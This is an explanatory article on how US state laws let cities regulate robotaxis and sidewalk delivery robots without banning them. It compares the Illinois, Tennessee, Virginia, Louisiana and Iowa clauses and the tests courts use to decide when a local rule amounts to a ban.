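# Laws that let cities regulate a technology but not ban it, and local control over AI deployment

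## Where a city's power to regulate comes from and how it is taken away

A permit-but-not-prohibit clause is a provision of US state law that lets a city or county regulate a technology within its borders but not ban it. It is one form of preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces or limits the rules of a lower one. State legislatures have used some form of preemption against local rules on ridesharing, delivery robots and, most recently, automated vehicles, which are cars and trucks that software can drive without a human. How much power a city loses under such a law depends on the powers it had before, and American cities get all their powers from their states.

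On 4 July 2026, dozens of driverless taxis stalled in the crowds at San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks. They belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. More than 30 of them got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in travel lanes, and the city's transit shuttles were stuck in the gridlock. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, had already held a hearing on Waymo in March, and after the fireworks one supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who has championed the industry, wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for new state standards, because he had little authority to set any himself.

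In California, two state agencies regulate automated vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits companies to test and deploy them, and the Public Utilities Commission permits companies to carry paying passengers in them. Laura Rubio-Cornejo, who heads Los Angeles's transport department, told the city council in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that no California city could license these companies or set operating requirements for them unless the legislature changed state law. A bill to let cities of more than 250,000 people write their own ordinances had failed in the 2023–24 session, when its author withdrew it. Without that power, Los Angeles staff could only ask Waymo to keep its cars out of particular areas during certain events, and they could not confirm that the company fully complied.

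### Dillon's rule and home rule

The US Constitution divides authority between the federal government and the states and never mentions cities. *Navigating the Waters between Local Autonomy and State Preemption* (Swindell, Stenberg and Svara, 2017) traces cities' resulting legal status to an 1868 opinion by John Dillon, a judge on Iowa's Supreme Court. Dillon regarded cities as administrative subdivisions of the state with no sovereignty of their own. His treatise on municipal corporations set out what is now called Dillon's rule. A city has only the powers that the state grants in express words, the powers that those words necessarily or fairly imply, and the powers essential to the city's declared purposes, "not simply convenient, but indispensable". If a reasonable doubt remains, the court decides against the city. Dillon distrusted the political machines that then ran many Midwestern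 cities and wanted state governments to be able to rein them in. The US Supreme Court took the same view of cities in 1903 and 1907.

Other judges disputed Dillon's view almost at once, and resistance was strongest in the western states. Home rule grew out of that resistance. Under home rule, a state grants its cities or counties general lawmaking power, so they do not need specific permission for each thing they do. Swindell and colleagues count 44 states with some form of home rule, though the weaker form only lets a city choose its structure of government from a list.

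Home rule and Dillon's rule lead to different results when a technology appears that the legislature has not yet addressed. A city with broad home rule can write an ordinance straight away. In a Dillon's rule state, the city's lawyers must first find an existing grant of power, such as the power to license vehicles for hire, and then persuade a court that it covers the new technology. Bauer, Funk and colleagues, writing for the National League of Cities, note that a city in such a state often cannot act on an emerging technology without the state's express permission.

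However, a state can still overrule a city that has home rule. Swindell and colleagues use Gordon Clark's distinction between initiative, a city's power to act without a specific grant, and immunity, its power to act without fear that the state will reverse it. Home rule gives cities a good deal of initiative but much less immunity, which covers only particular fields whose boundaries courts keep changing. San Francisco has a home-rule charter, but its mayor still had to write to the state about the stalled cars.

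### The police power and the right-of-way

Most local rules about vehicles rest on the police power, a government's general authority to make rules for public health, safety and welfare. Despite its name, it covers much more than policing, including building codes, noise limits, taxi licences and restaurant inspections. States hold this power in their own right and pass some of it to local governments. Under article XI of California's constitution, for example, a city may use it within city limits as long as its ordinances do not conflict with the state's general laws. State law preempts ordinances that do conflict.

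A city also manages the right-of-way, the public land used for streets, kerbs, sidewalks, cables and poles. It acts somewhat like a landlord, deciding who may dig, where vehicles may stop and which streets will close for a parade. *Federal, State, and Local Governance of Automated Vehicles* (Brown, Rodriguez and Hoang, 2018) lists the planning and upkeep of rights-of-way, parking policy and street design among the main local roles in transport. Because these powers concern the land rather than the technology used on it, a city often keeps them after the state has taken over regulation of the technology.

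Austin could ticket Waymo's cars like any others. By July 2026, the company had run up $9,325 in parking fines there, including fines for 64 violations in tow-away zones, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. The fines were small for a company of Waymo's size, and its cars kept parking illegally. Santa Monica had more success regulating Waymo's use of land than its use of streets. In July 2026, the city won a court order that paused overnight work at Waymo's charging sites on Broadway, while the cars continued to serve the city. In *Court Grants City's Request for Preliminary Injunction Pausing Overnight Operations* (2026), the City of Santa Monica said the case had never been about whether automated vehicles belong there.

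A city's powers over land do not let it force a company to cooperate. Los Angeles, which will host the Olympic Games in 2028, can close any street around the venues, but it cannot make a robotaxi company load those closures into its software or share the trip data that would show whether its cars avoided the closed streets. Rubio-Cornejo thought it unclear whether companies would do either voluntarily, even for the length of an event.

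### Preemption

Courts recognise three kinds of preemption. Brown and colleagues define them for federal and state law, but the same three apply between a state and its cities.

Express preemption is the simplest kind. The legislature states in the statute that it overrides local rules, and any remaining dispute is about which rules the wording covers. In 2015 Tennessee's legislature forbade local governments to ban automated vehicles that met the applicable safety rules, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2017. Both laws are express, but they took away only the power to ban. Pennsylvania went much further in 2022, when its legislature put the state transport department in charge of regulating automated vehicles. In May 2026 a Philadelphia official told the city council that the city was "entirely preempted", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

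Courts infer field preemption, without an explicit statement in the law, when the higher government has legislated so thoroughly on a subject that it leaves no room for lower governments to add rules, even harmless ones. California's constitution similarly bars cities from regulating matters that the legislature has given the Public Utilities Commission power to regulate, but it does so by explicit rule.

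Conflict preemption applies when a local rule conflicts with a higher law, which can happen in two ways. In the first, nobody could obey both. If a state required a stalled robotaxi to stay put until an inspector arrived, and a city required its owner to tow it at once, the owner would have to break one of the rules. In the second, people could obey both, but the local rule would defeat the purpose of the higher law. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) reports that Sameer Kanal, a councillor in Portland, Oregon, wants city code to require a human driver in every vehicle. If a state had licensed driverless taxis, a company could comply with both by putting a driver in each one, but the state's permission to run without drivers would then be useless, and a court would have good reason to strike down the local rule.

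State and federal governments can both preempt, or override, a city's rules. Swindell and colleagues describe how Phoenix was deciding where in the city people could fly drones when Arizona's legislature reserved drone regulation to the state. Shortly afterwards, the Federal Aviation Administration claimed jurisdiction over all airspace down to the ground, which displaced the state in turn. The Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law, but it also reserves to the states the powers it does not give the federal government. Cities have no comparable protection from their own state, apart from any home rule its constitution secures. Some legislatures not only cancel local rules but also penalize disobedience, for example by cutting state aid or making local officials personally liable.

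The main argument for preemption is that rules should be uniform. A robotaxi may cross several municipal borders in one trip, and Waymo's Los Angeles service area included Beverly Hills, Culver City, Inglewood and Santa Monica as well as Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Transportation said in its 2018 guidance, *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, that conflicting state and local rules create confusion and barriers. The League's researchers counter that a single statewide rule fits no city's streets particularly well. The League represents cities and so has an interest in the question, but its count of state laws shows legislatures moving in both directions. Across artificial intelligence, ground drones and facial recognition, 51 percent of states limited local authority in at least one area, and 37 percent expanded it in at least one.

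The trend toward states overriding cities is clearer for automated vehicles. Pickar counts more than 16 states whose laws preempt city rules, and reports that in late July 2026 none of the 12 US cities with robotaxis on their streets could regulate them. Portland has no robotaxi service yet, and its councillors want to write rules before the 2027 legislative session, when they expect legislators to consider a bill that would override those rules.

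### Who regulates what on the road

Federal, state and city governments have long had settled roles in regulating road transport. According to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, the federal government regulates the design and equipment of vehicles, states regulate licensing, and states and cities share the regulation of operation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency, sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors and can order recalls. States register cars, license drivers, set insurance requirements and write the traffic code. Cities manage kerbs and streets, enforce traffic law alongside the state, and in many places issue permits to taxis and other services.

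This division assumes that the vehicle and the driver are separate. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, combines the two. The 2018 federal guidance accepted that the legal terms "driver" and "operator" may include an automated system.

When a human driver passes a stopped school bus, the fault is one of operation, so a local officer writes a ticket and the state may suspend the driver's licence. When a robotaxi does it, there is no licence to suspend, and the fault probably lies in software that the whole fleet shares, which looks much more like a design defect. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. When some of its cars also drove through construction zones at speed, the company recalled thousands of vehicles.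 That remedy came from the law on faulty equipment, although the same behaviour by a human would have been bad driving.

The federal government now plans to regulate how automated vehicles drive. NHTSA intends to set standards for their "behavioral competencies," with tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. In its September 2026 national strategy, the transport department promised the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency. The strategy is not binding (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*), but the standards would be. NHTSA has traditionally interpreted its power over a vehicle's "performance" as excluding compliance with state and local traffic law. State governors were already uneasy about losing that boundary in 2018, when federal officials conceded that safety standards for self-driving vehicles would probably raise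 questions about preemption. In the National Governors Association's *Preparing the Future of Transportation*, the governors objected to that statement.

States have also acted. California's DMV regulates safety and manufacturing standards for automated vehicles, which was once a federal role. The Philadelphia Parking Authority oversees taxis, limousines and ride-hailing locally, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city's lack of power over driverless cars* (2026), but the state of Pennsylvania regulates driverless taxis.

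Cities have the most to lose when the line between managing traffic and regulating the driving system blurs, because almost any local rule for a robotaxi can be described as either. For example, a limit on where a robotaxi may stop for passengers is traffic management, which is local, but it is also an instruction to the driving system, which a federal or state agency may claim the power to regulate. Brown and colleagues warned in 2018 that a loose definition of "performance" in a proposed federal statute could even prevent cities from charging automated vehicles for using congested streets or kerbs. Congress had not passed the statute when they wrote, and Buckley and colleagues still describe the federal framework as incomplete, so courts have had little opportunity to settle the question.

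City, state and federal roles in regulating robotaxis now overlap, as the problem of blocked fire engines shows. In March 2026, firefighters told San Francisco's supervisors that stopped robotaxis could seriously hinder emergency crews. In July, NHTSA's chief called on robotaxi companies to fix the problem. By October, the state had set a penalty for vehicles that block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). San Francisco had no comparable power over the companies.

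How a state divides power with its cities therefore matters in at least three ways. One question is whether cities can still experiment when they may regulate a service but not refuse it. Portland's councillors are debating caps on fleet size, per-mile fees and compulsory data sharing, and other cities could learn from the results if the legislature lets the rules stand. The second question is about safety, and it arose in San Francisco, where the trouble was over who can order a service off the streets after an incident and how quickly. The third and hardest is whether a city's residents or the voters of the whole state should have the last word. In Philadelphia, about 100 people rallied outside City Hall in May 2026 to urge their council to push back against driverless cars, but the councilmember who chaired the hearing acknowledged that the city could not stop the cars.

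## What the clauses say and how they differ from other limits on cities

Philadelphia cannot ban driverless cars or write rules for them. In Illinois, the General Assembly's 2017 statute, *Public Act 100-0352*, took away the power to ban automated vehicles but left cities some power to regulate them. It took effect on 1 June 2018. The clause is one paragraph long, and its wording determines much of what a city can still do.

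### The Illinois clause

Under the paragraph's opening clause, no unit of local government may enact an ordinance "prohibiting the use of" vehicles equipped with an automated driving system "on its roadways". The definition includes systems that can drive only in a limited area or in limited conditions, so the clause protects a robotaxi confined to central Chicago. It does not protect a car that has only lane-keeping and cruise control, because a human still does part of the driving.

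The next sentence preserves a local government's authority to regulate these vehicles "for traffic control purposes". The legislature did not define that phrase, but it put the clause in a section of the Vehicle Code that begins with a list of sixteen things local authorities may do on their own streets. These include regulating parking, running traffic signals, creating one-way streets and setting speeds in public parks. Local authorities may also regulate or prohibit turns at intersections by "specified types of vehicles". A city that barred automated vehicles from turning left at one dangerous junction would therefore have a good case that it was controlling traffic, provided it put up the signs that the section requires for turning rules.

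A city would find it much harder to describe a per-mile fee, or a duty to hand over trip data, as traffic control. Whether such a rule could stand would depend on the next sentence, which bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles "in a manner inconsistent with this Code". If the Vehicle Code had no provision on trip data, a local data rule would be neither protected as traffic control nor barred as inconsistent with the Code. Chicago could defend the rule under its home-rule powers, but a small town without home rule would have a weaker case.

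The paragraph ends by citing the provision of the Illinois constitution that lets home-rule cities exercise powers alongside the state unless the legislature specifically limits them. Because the legislature expressly invoked that provision, Chicago cannot claim that home rule exempts it.

Lawmakers took some of this wording from a motorcycle clause already in the same section. The two clauses have nearly identical sentences on traffic control, inconsistent rules and home rule, but their openings differ. Under the motorcycle clause, a city may not enact or enforce an ordinance that applies only to motorcycles if its "principal purpose" is to keep them off a highway, or a portion of one, that federal or state money helped pay for. A court must therefore look into the city's reasons, and even a ban on a single stretch of road can be unlawful. The automated-vehicle clause has no test of purpose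 and does not mention portions of a highway. If a city closed one street to robotaxis, a court would have to decide whether it had prohibited their use "on its roadways" or had only controlled traffic there.

Questions about the Illinois clause have rarely come up. A table of state laws in Buckley and colleagues, current to about June 2023, lists Illinois as allowing only testing, with a licensed operator in the vehicle. In 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, were opposing a proposed pilot project in the state, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* (2026). The clause is still in the code, with the same wording, as subsection (e-10) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Powers of local authorities*. If the state allows driverless services, the clause will already prevent Chicago from refusing them.

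### Tennessee's two clauses

Tennessee's legislature had enacted a similar clause in April 2015. Section 55-8-202 of the state code, which Counsel Stack's *Motor vehicles equipped with autonomous technology* (2026) reproduces, bars any "political subdivision", meaning a city, county or other local body, from prohibiting the use of a vehicle with autonomous technology "by ordinance, resolution, or any other means". That wording would cover an order from a mayor or a police chief, which the Illinois clause might not, because it mentions only ordinances. But Tennessee's protection holds only if the vehicle "otherwise complies with all safety regulations of the political subdivision", a condition that Illinois lacks.

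On a natural reading, a city could set its own safety regulations and keep out vehicles that broke them. For example, it might have required that firefighters have a way to move a stalled car. A rule requiring a human behind the wheel would have been harder to justify under the condition because, although it is a safety regulation, no driverless service could meet it.

The original bill gave companies less protection. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 598* (2015) would have stopped cities from banning a vehicle "solely on the basis of being equipped with autonomous technology", so a city could still have banned automated vehicles if it had a further reason, such as congestion. The enacted clause omits those words and applies whatever the city's reason.

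Tennessee's cities had this much room for about two years, until the legislature passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2017 (Tennessee General Assembly, *Public Chapter No. 474*, 2017). Under the Act, no local government may "prohibit or regulate" the use of a vehicle operated by an automated driving system, as long as the vehicle complies with the Act and with "all laws of the political subdivision". The more sensible reading is that an automated vehicle must obey the speed limits, parking rules and street closures that bind everyone, and that the city may add nothing aimed at automation. A literal reading would be circular, because the Act would then protect only vehicles that already obey the city's regulations. Another section supports the first reading by making the Act the exclusive law on authorizing these vehicles, including for commercial use, which rules out a city licence or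 a cap on fleet size.

The state replaced the local conditions with its own. A vehicle may drive without a human on board if it can obey the traffic code, can bring itself to a reasonably safe state when its system fails, and is registered as an automated vehicle. Until July 2021, it also needed at least $5 million in liability insurance per incident.

In practice, the 2017 Act leaves Tennessee cities almost no power to write safety regulations for robotaxis, and the state belongs among those with full preemption. But the legislature never repealed the 2015 clause, which is still in the 2026 code, a few chapters away from the newer provision, now section 55-30-105 (Counsel Stack, *Prohibited regulation by political subdivision*, 2026). Anyone who read only the older section would think Nashville could write such regulations.

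Nashville can still enforce rules that others have written. An amendment that took effect on 13 April 2026 set up a process for handling traffic violations by automated vehicles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Statutes and Regulations* (2026), a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson. The bill as the Senate amended it lets a local police agency adopt its own policy on notices and citations if the policy follows the state's process, according to LegiList's summary, *SB 2253* (2026). NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law* reported that legislators worked with Waymo on the law.

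### Virginia's sidewalk robots

Laws on personal delivery devices, the small robots that carry food and parcels along sidewalks, divide power in more varied ways. Arlington, a dense county next to Washington, says in *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* (2026) that it has "no regulatory control" over the robots and may not prohibit them, but can adopt safety ordinances, for example to keep them away from hospitals and firehouses. Avride was about to begin a pilot of about two weeks there, with one or two robots mapping the sidewalks.

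A Virginia county with no regulatory control could still keep robots away from hospitals because the state has separate rules for the roadside and the sidewalk.

Virginia's roadside rule for delivery robots is a true regulate-but-not-ban clause. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, a robot may travel along the side of a road if no sidewalk or crosswalk is available and the speed limit is 25 miles per hour or less. A locality may not prohibit this on its own roads, but it may adopt additional requirements "designed to maintain safety". The clause places the same limit on the Commonwealth Transportation Board, a state body.

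On sidewalks, where the robots mostly travel, a locality has nearly the opposite powers. The Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths* lets it prohibit the robots on "designated sidewalks or crosswalks" if it posts signs, with a penalty of at most $50. Unless the code expressly provides otherwise, the locality may not regulate their design, maintenance, licensing, insurance or cargo, or charge for them. Arlington could therefore close the sidewalk outside a hospital to Avride's robots, but it could not charge a fee per robot or require more than the $100,000 of liability insurance that state law requires. The county's statement that it may not prohibit the robots is right for Arlington as a whole, but it may prohibit them on particular sidewalks. The code sets no limit on how many sidewalks a locality may designate, although a county that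 designated all of them would risk a lawsuit.

Localities nearly lost even this. *Local authority to regulate or prohibit delivery robots on sidewalks and streets*, an account by the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo), describes a bill that would have ended local power to regulate or prohibit the robots on sidewalks, crosswalks and roadways, and raised their weight limit from 50 to 200 pounds. VACo negotiated with the bill's sponsor, and a Senate committee approved the revised version 15–0. VACo had an interest in advertising its success, but the code supports its account.

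### Louisiana and Tennessee change the same sentence

In 2021 the Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 147* expressly allowed a local government to prohibit delivery robots if it determined that "the prohibition is in the interest of public safety". The Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026), now Act 437, replaced "prohibited" with "regulated" and "prohibition" with "regulation" in that provision. It also required that local rules not be inconsistent with the state's own rules on the robots. The changes took effect on 29 May 2026.

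Act 437 took away localities' power to ban robots and mostly confirmed a regulatory power they already had, since the earlier law required robots to comply with applicable local regulations. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), the official summary, describes the act as a change from prohibition to regulation, which suggests that cities gained more than they did.

Unlike the Illinois and Virginia clauses, the new text does not state that a locality may not ban the robots. A company would have to argue from other provisions that a city cannot ban them. Act 437 lets a business operate a robot "in any pedestrian or nonpedestrian area of the state", and a citywide ban would plainly be inconsistent with that. The current section, the Louisiana Legislature's *Local authority regulation*, keeps the word "prohibited" only for airport authorities, which may still ban the robots in the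 interest of public safety. A court would probably infer that the legislature left the word out for cities on purpose.

Louisiana's Act 437 took away cities' power to ban the robots and also let the robots use more roads. They had been allowed in bicycle lanes, on shoulders and on the sides of roads where the posted limit was 35 miles per hour or less, and the act raised that threshold to 55. The robots can weigh almost 500 pounds before loading. A town that wanted to keep them off a 55-mile-per-hour road would now have to defend its rule as a regulation, not a ban.

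Tennessee's robot law had a nearly identical sentence. The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB2836* let local governments prohibit the robots if they found it necessary for public safety, but gave them no express power to regulate. That is close to a ban-only clause, which lets a locality keep a service out but not set rules for it. A bill introduced in January 2026 would have removed the power to prohibit, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1625* (2026). LegiList's *SB 1625* (2026) shows that the Senate amended the bill on 9 February to keep that power and add a power to regulate. The final law took effect on 1 July, according to CTAS's *2026 Index of Acts* (2026), a University of Tennessee guide for county officials.

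In the first half of 2026, the Louisiana and Tennessee legislatures took up almost the same sentence. Local governments in Louisiana lost the power to ban delivery robots, while those in Tennessee kept it and gained the power to regulate them. Nashville can now regulate or ban delivery robots but can do neither to robotaxis.

### Iowa's exception

Most of the Iowa Legislature's *Regulation by local authorities* (2026) comes close to full preemption of local rules on delivery robots, but an exception changes its effect considerably. A city may not regulate the robots' operation, equipment, licensing, registration or taxation in ways inconsistent with state law. The section specifically bars extra fees, extra licences, and additional restrictions on hours, areas of operation, equipment or cargo.

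But the same section lets a city prohibit robots on "certain roads and pedestrian areas" if operating them there would be a safety hazard. Unlike Virginia's localities, Iowa's must show a hazard before they close a sidewalk to robots, and "certain" suggests that they cannot prohibit them everywhere.

The combination could lead to odd results. Suppose a city wants to keep robots off a path between eight and nine in the morning, when children crowd it on their way to school. The city may not restrict hours, but it may close the path altogether if it can show a hazard. A court might accept the one-hour closure as a smaller use of the same power. Otherwise, the city would have to either close the path all day or leave it open.

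The Texas and Utah clauses are simpler. A Texas locality may regulate the robots "in a manner not inconsistent with" state law (Public.Law, *Local Authority Regulation*). A Utah locality "may reasonably regulate" them after discussions with the companies (Counsel Stack). Neither provision mentions a ban, so both states are in roughly the same position as Louisiana is now, although Louisiana's cities have the added difficulty that their legislature deliberately deleted the word.

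### Full preemption and the other types

The model for full preemption of automated-vehicle rules comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation in which state legislators and businesses draft bills for states to copy. Under ALEC's *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*, only the state may regulate the operation of vehicles with driving automation systems. Cities and counties may not "prohibit, restrict, or regulate" them, and any existing local ordinance that does so becomes void.

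The model act removes local authority only over actions taken "on the basis of those vehicles being equipped with driving automation systems", and its stated purpose is to preserve traditional state and local powers over vehicles and traffic. Without this restriction, a city could hardly enforce speed limits, because ALEC's definition covers everything from full automation to simple driver assistance, such as steering support, which many ordinary cars now have.

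A city that wants to keep a bus lane clear during the evening rush could forbid all vehicles to stop there. That rule should be legal under the ALEC act, the Tennessee law and the Illinois law, because it applies to everyone. If the city forbids only robotaxis to stop there, Illinois law probably allows the rule as traffic control, but the ALEC act and the Tennessee law do not. All three prohibit a citywide ban on robotaxis. The practical difference between the permit-but-not-prohibit clause and full preemption is therefore that the clause lets a city single out the technology, which it needs to do whenever automated vehicles cause a problem that other vehicles do not.

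Texas enacted full preemption in 2017. Its local governments may not impose a franchise or any other regulation related to the operation of automated vehicles. Rules for all vehicles still apply, as Austin's parking fines against Waymo show. A 2025 state law created a permit system for commercial services under the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to Baker Donelson.

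Legislatures have used two other types of preemption for ridesharing. Alabama's law is ban-only, while Illinois set a statewide minimum that cities may make stricter but not looser. It is unclear whether a city may ban a service under minimum-standard preemption. A ban is the strictest possible rule, so a court might allow it, but a court could also hold that a legislature that sets conditions for a service intends the service to exist.

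| Type | May ban | May regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit-but-not-prohibit clause | No | Yes, within limits the state sets | Automated vehicles in Illinois |
| Full preemption | No | No, apart from rules for all vehicles | Automated vehicles in Texas and Tennessee; ALEC's model act |
| Ban-only clause | Yes | No | Ridesharing in Alabama; delivery robots in Tennessee until July 2026 |
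| Minimum-standard preemption | Unclear unless the statute settles it | Yes, if stricter than the state | Ridesharing in Illinois |

Some laws fit more than one row. Virginia law applies something close to a ban-only clause to robots on sidewalks, and a permit-but-not-prohibit clause to robots on the roadside where the sidewalk ends.

### How many states have each type

State laws that preempt local authority over automated vehicles have been counted in total but not by type. The table in Buckley and colleagues' April 2026 study covers 35 states and the District of Columbia and marks 17 states as preempting local authority. Its data date from about June 2023.

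The table has a single column for preemption, so Illinois gets the same tick as Texas. Of the 17 states with a tick, Illinois has a permit-but-not-prohibit clause, and Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Texas have full preemption. The table doesn't show which kind the other 13 have. Citing 17 as the number of states where cities have no say over robotaxis therefore overstates the total by at least one.

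The figures for delivery robots are older and rougher. At least 23 states had some law on them at the end of 2022, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, which drew partly on data from the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center. The center also published *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker* (Clamann, Podsiad and Cover, 2023). The laws differ widely even on basic matters. Georgia allowed robots of up to 500 pounds at 4 miles per hour on sidewalks, while New Hampshire allowed 10 miles per hour but only 80 pounds. Clemens wrote in *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (March 2026) that most states had still done nothing. He works for a think tank that favours faster deployment and would like Congress to set baseline standards.

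Neither count separates laws by how much power they leave to cities. In Virginia, Louisiana, Iowa, Tennessee, Texas and Utah, cities keep some power aimed specifically at delivery robots, either to close a sidewalk or to set conditions, though six states are too few to represent the rest. Iowa, Tennessee, Texas and Utah are also among the 17 states that preempt local rules on automated vehicles. Austin's council could at least try to write an ordinance limiting where delivery robots may go, but it could not do the same for robotaxis.

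## When a local rule amounts to a ban

A city that may regulate robotaxis but not ban them could write a rule so strict that no company could meet it. Such a rule is an effective prohibition, meaning a regulation that stops the service in practice. If courts looked only at a rule's form, a city could ban anything by calling the ban a regulation, but if they struck down every rule that costs a company money, cities would have little power to regulate. The Illinois clause does not specify how much restriction counts as "prohibiting". The most developed tests come from older disputes over street hawkers, telephone networks and oil wells, each of which arose under a different kind of law.

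### Toronto's street hawkers

In the 1890s, Ontario law let city councils pass by-laws to license, regulate and govern hawkers, who sold goods in the street. Toronto used this power to bar hawkers from some streets in its main business district. A hawker named Virgo challenged the by-law, and the case reached the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal. In *Toronto v Virgo* (1896), the Privy Council held that the city had exceeded its power.

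Lord Davey, who gave the judgment, reasoned that a power to regulate a trade seems to imply "the continued existence of that which is to be regulated". Ontario's legislature had expressly granted powers to prevent or prohibit things elsewhere in the same Act, so it could have done the same here if it had wanted to let the city ban the trade. He accepted that regulation may restrict a trade's hours and, to some extent, its locations, when a city needs to prevent a nuisance or keep order. But Toronto had not argued that the hawkers were causing a nuisance, and it had shut them out of a substantial and important part of the city.

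Virgo could still sell his goods in the rest of Toronto, so a rule may be a prohibition even if it covers only part of a city. The city's reason also mattered, because the by-law would have been much easier to defend if Toronto had shown that hawkers' carts were blocking fire engines on those streets.

The case was about the limits of a power that a legislature had granted, not about preemption, and it does not bind American courts. But many of them have read grants to their own cities in the same way. This reading is consistent with Dillon's rule and with statutes that distinguish regulating from prohibiting. Louisiana replaced "prohibited" with "regulated" in its delivery-robot law, which is the kind of evidence Lord Davey relied on.

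*Virgo* is less useful when a city restricts a trade by raising its costs. Toronto's hawkers were either allowed on a street or barred from it. A city that lets hawkers enter every street for $1,000 a day has not formally banned them.

### The telecommunications test

Congress dealt with indirect bans in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Under 47 U.S.C. § 253, no state or local requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide a telecommunications service. The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* that this does not stop a state from keeping its own cities out of the business. Section 332(c)(7) applies the same words to local decisions about where mobile-phone antennas may go, but otherwise leaves zoning to local governments. Both sections are federal limits on states and cities, with much the same structure as a permit-but-not-prohibit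 clause.

Under section 253, a court or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that administers the Act, first looks for a legal requirement, which can be an ordinance, a permit condition or a refusal to process applications. It then decides whether the requirement prohibits service or has the effect of prohibiting it. If so, the city can still win by showing that the rule falls within a power the section protects, such as managing the right-of-way or charging "fair and reasonable compensation" for its use, as long as the city treats competing companies alike.

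Most of the litigation has been about what "the effect of prohibiting" means. The FCC set out its test in 1997, in a dispute over a Huntington Park, California, rule that barred outdoor payphones on private property in the central business district. Under the test, a rule has a prohibitive effect if it "materially inhibits or limits" a company's ability to compete in a fair and balanced legal and regulatory environment. The FCC let the city's rule stand because the payphone companies had not shown that it shut them out of the market, although Toronto had lost on rather similar facts.

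Federal appeals courts disagreed about how much a company had to prove. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in 2008 that a company suing San Diego County had to show an actual or effective prohibition, not just the possibility of one.

The FCC then made its test much stricter for cities. In August 2018, it ruled that even temporary moratoria on permits were prohibitions, with a narrow exception for emergencies. In a separate order that September, it ruled that a local requirement can materially inhibit service without making it impossible, and that the Act protects companies that want to add capacity or improve their service as well as those entering a new market. Cities could charge for small antennas on street poles only if the fee roughly matched their costs, those costs were reasonable, and the fee was no higher than what similar competitors paid. The FCC presumed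 that $270 a year per antenna was acceptable.

Local governments challenged both orders in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of what the FCC had done. The FCC had treated every fee above cost as a prohibition, though a fee slightly above cost would hardly keep a phone company out of Portland. It reasoned that high fees in lucrative cities use up money that companies would otherwise spend on networks elsewhere, so that the fees together reduce service across the country. Two of the three judges accepted this. The third thought the FCC had not adequately explained why every fee above cost amounts to a prohibition, which seems the better view if "prohibiting" is to keep anything like its ordinary meaning. The panel did strike down the FCC's requirements that local rules about the appearance of antennas be "objective" and no more burdensome than the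 rules for other infrastructure.

The FCC's reading now carries less weight in court than it did in 2020. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, it held that trial courts hearing civil enforcement suits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the law. A city sued by a phone company over antenna fees can therefore ask the judge to decide afresh whether a fee above cost amounts to a ban. On 30 September 2025, the FCC opened two proceedings, one on wireless and one on wireline networks, to consider further limits on local permitting.

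### Fracking in Colorado and Texas

Disputes over fracking, which breaks up underground rock with pressurised fluid to release oil and gas, led courts and legislatures to develop tests for when state law preempts local rules. In 2012, voters in Longmont, Colorado, amended the city's charter to ban fracking within the city. A year later, voters in Fort Collins approved a five-year moratorium so that the city could study the effects on health and property values. No Colorado statute expressly barred local fracking bans, but a state commission licensed drilling and regulated it in detail.

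In May 2016, the Colorado Supreme Court struck down Longmont's fracking ban and Fort Collins's five-year moratorium. It applied conflict preemption, asking whether each local rule would materially impede the state's interest in efficient and responsible oil and gas development. Longmont's ban made the state's fracking rules pointless inside the city, since a driller who followed every one of them still could not frack. Fort Collins argued that its measure was only temporary, but the court said five years was a long time and the effect would be the same while it lasted. The rulings left local governments some power over drilling, and in 2019 the legislature expanded it by letting them regulate the siting and surface effects of wells, as long as their rules are necessary and reasonable.

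The Colorado court's "materially impede" test resembles the FCC's "materially inhibit" test, but it measures damage to a state policy rather than the burden on a company. It is therefore hard to apply where a state has no policy on a technology.

Texas went through the same dispute faster. Voters in Denton, a city north of Dallas that sits on a large gas field, banned fracking in November 2014 with about 59 percent of the vote. The state's land office and an industry group sued the city the next day. In May 2015, the governor signed House Bill 40, and Denton's council repealed the ban the following month.

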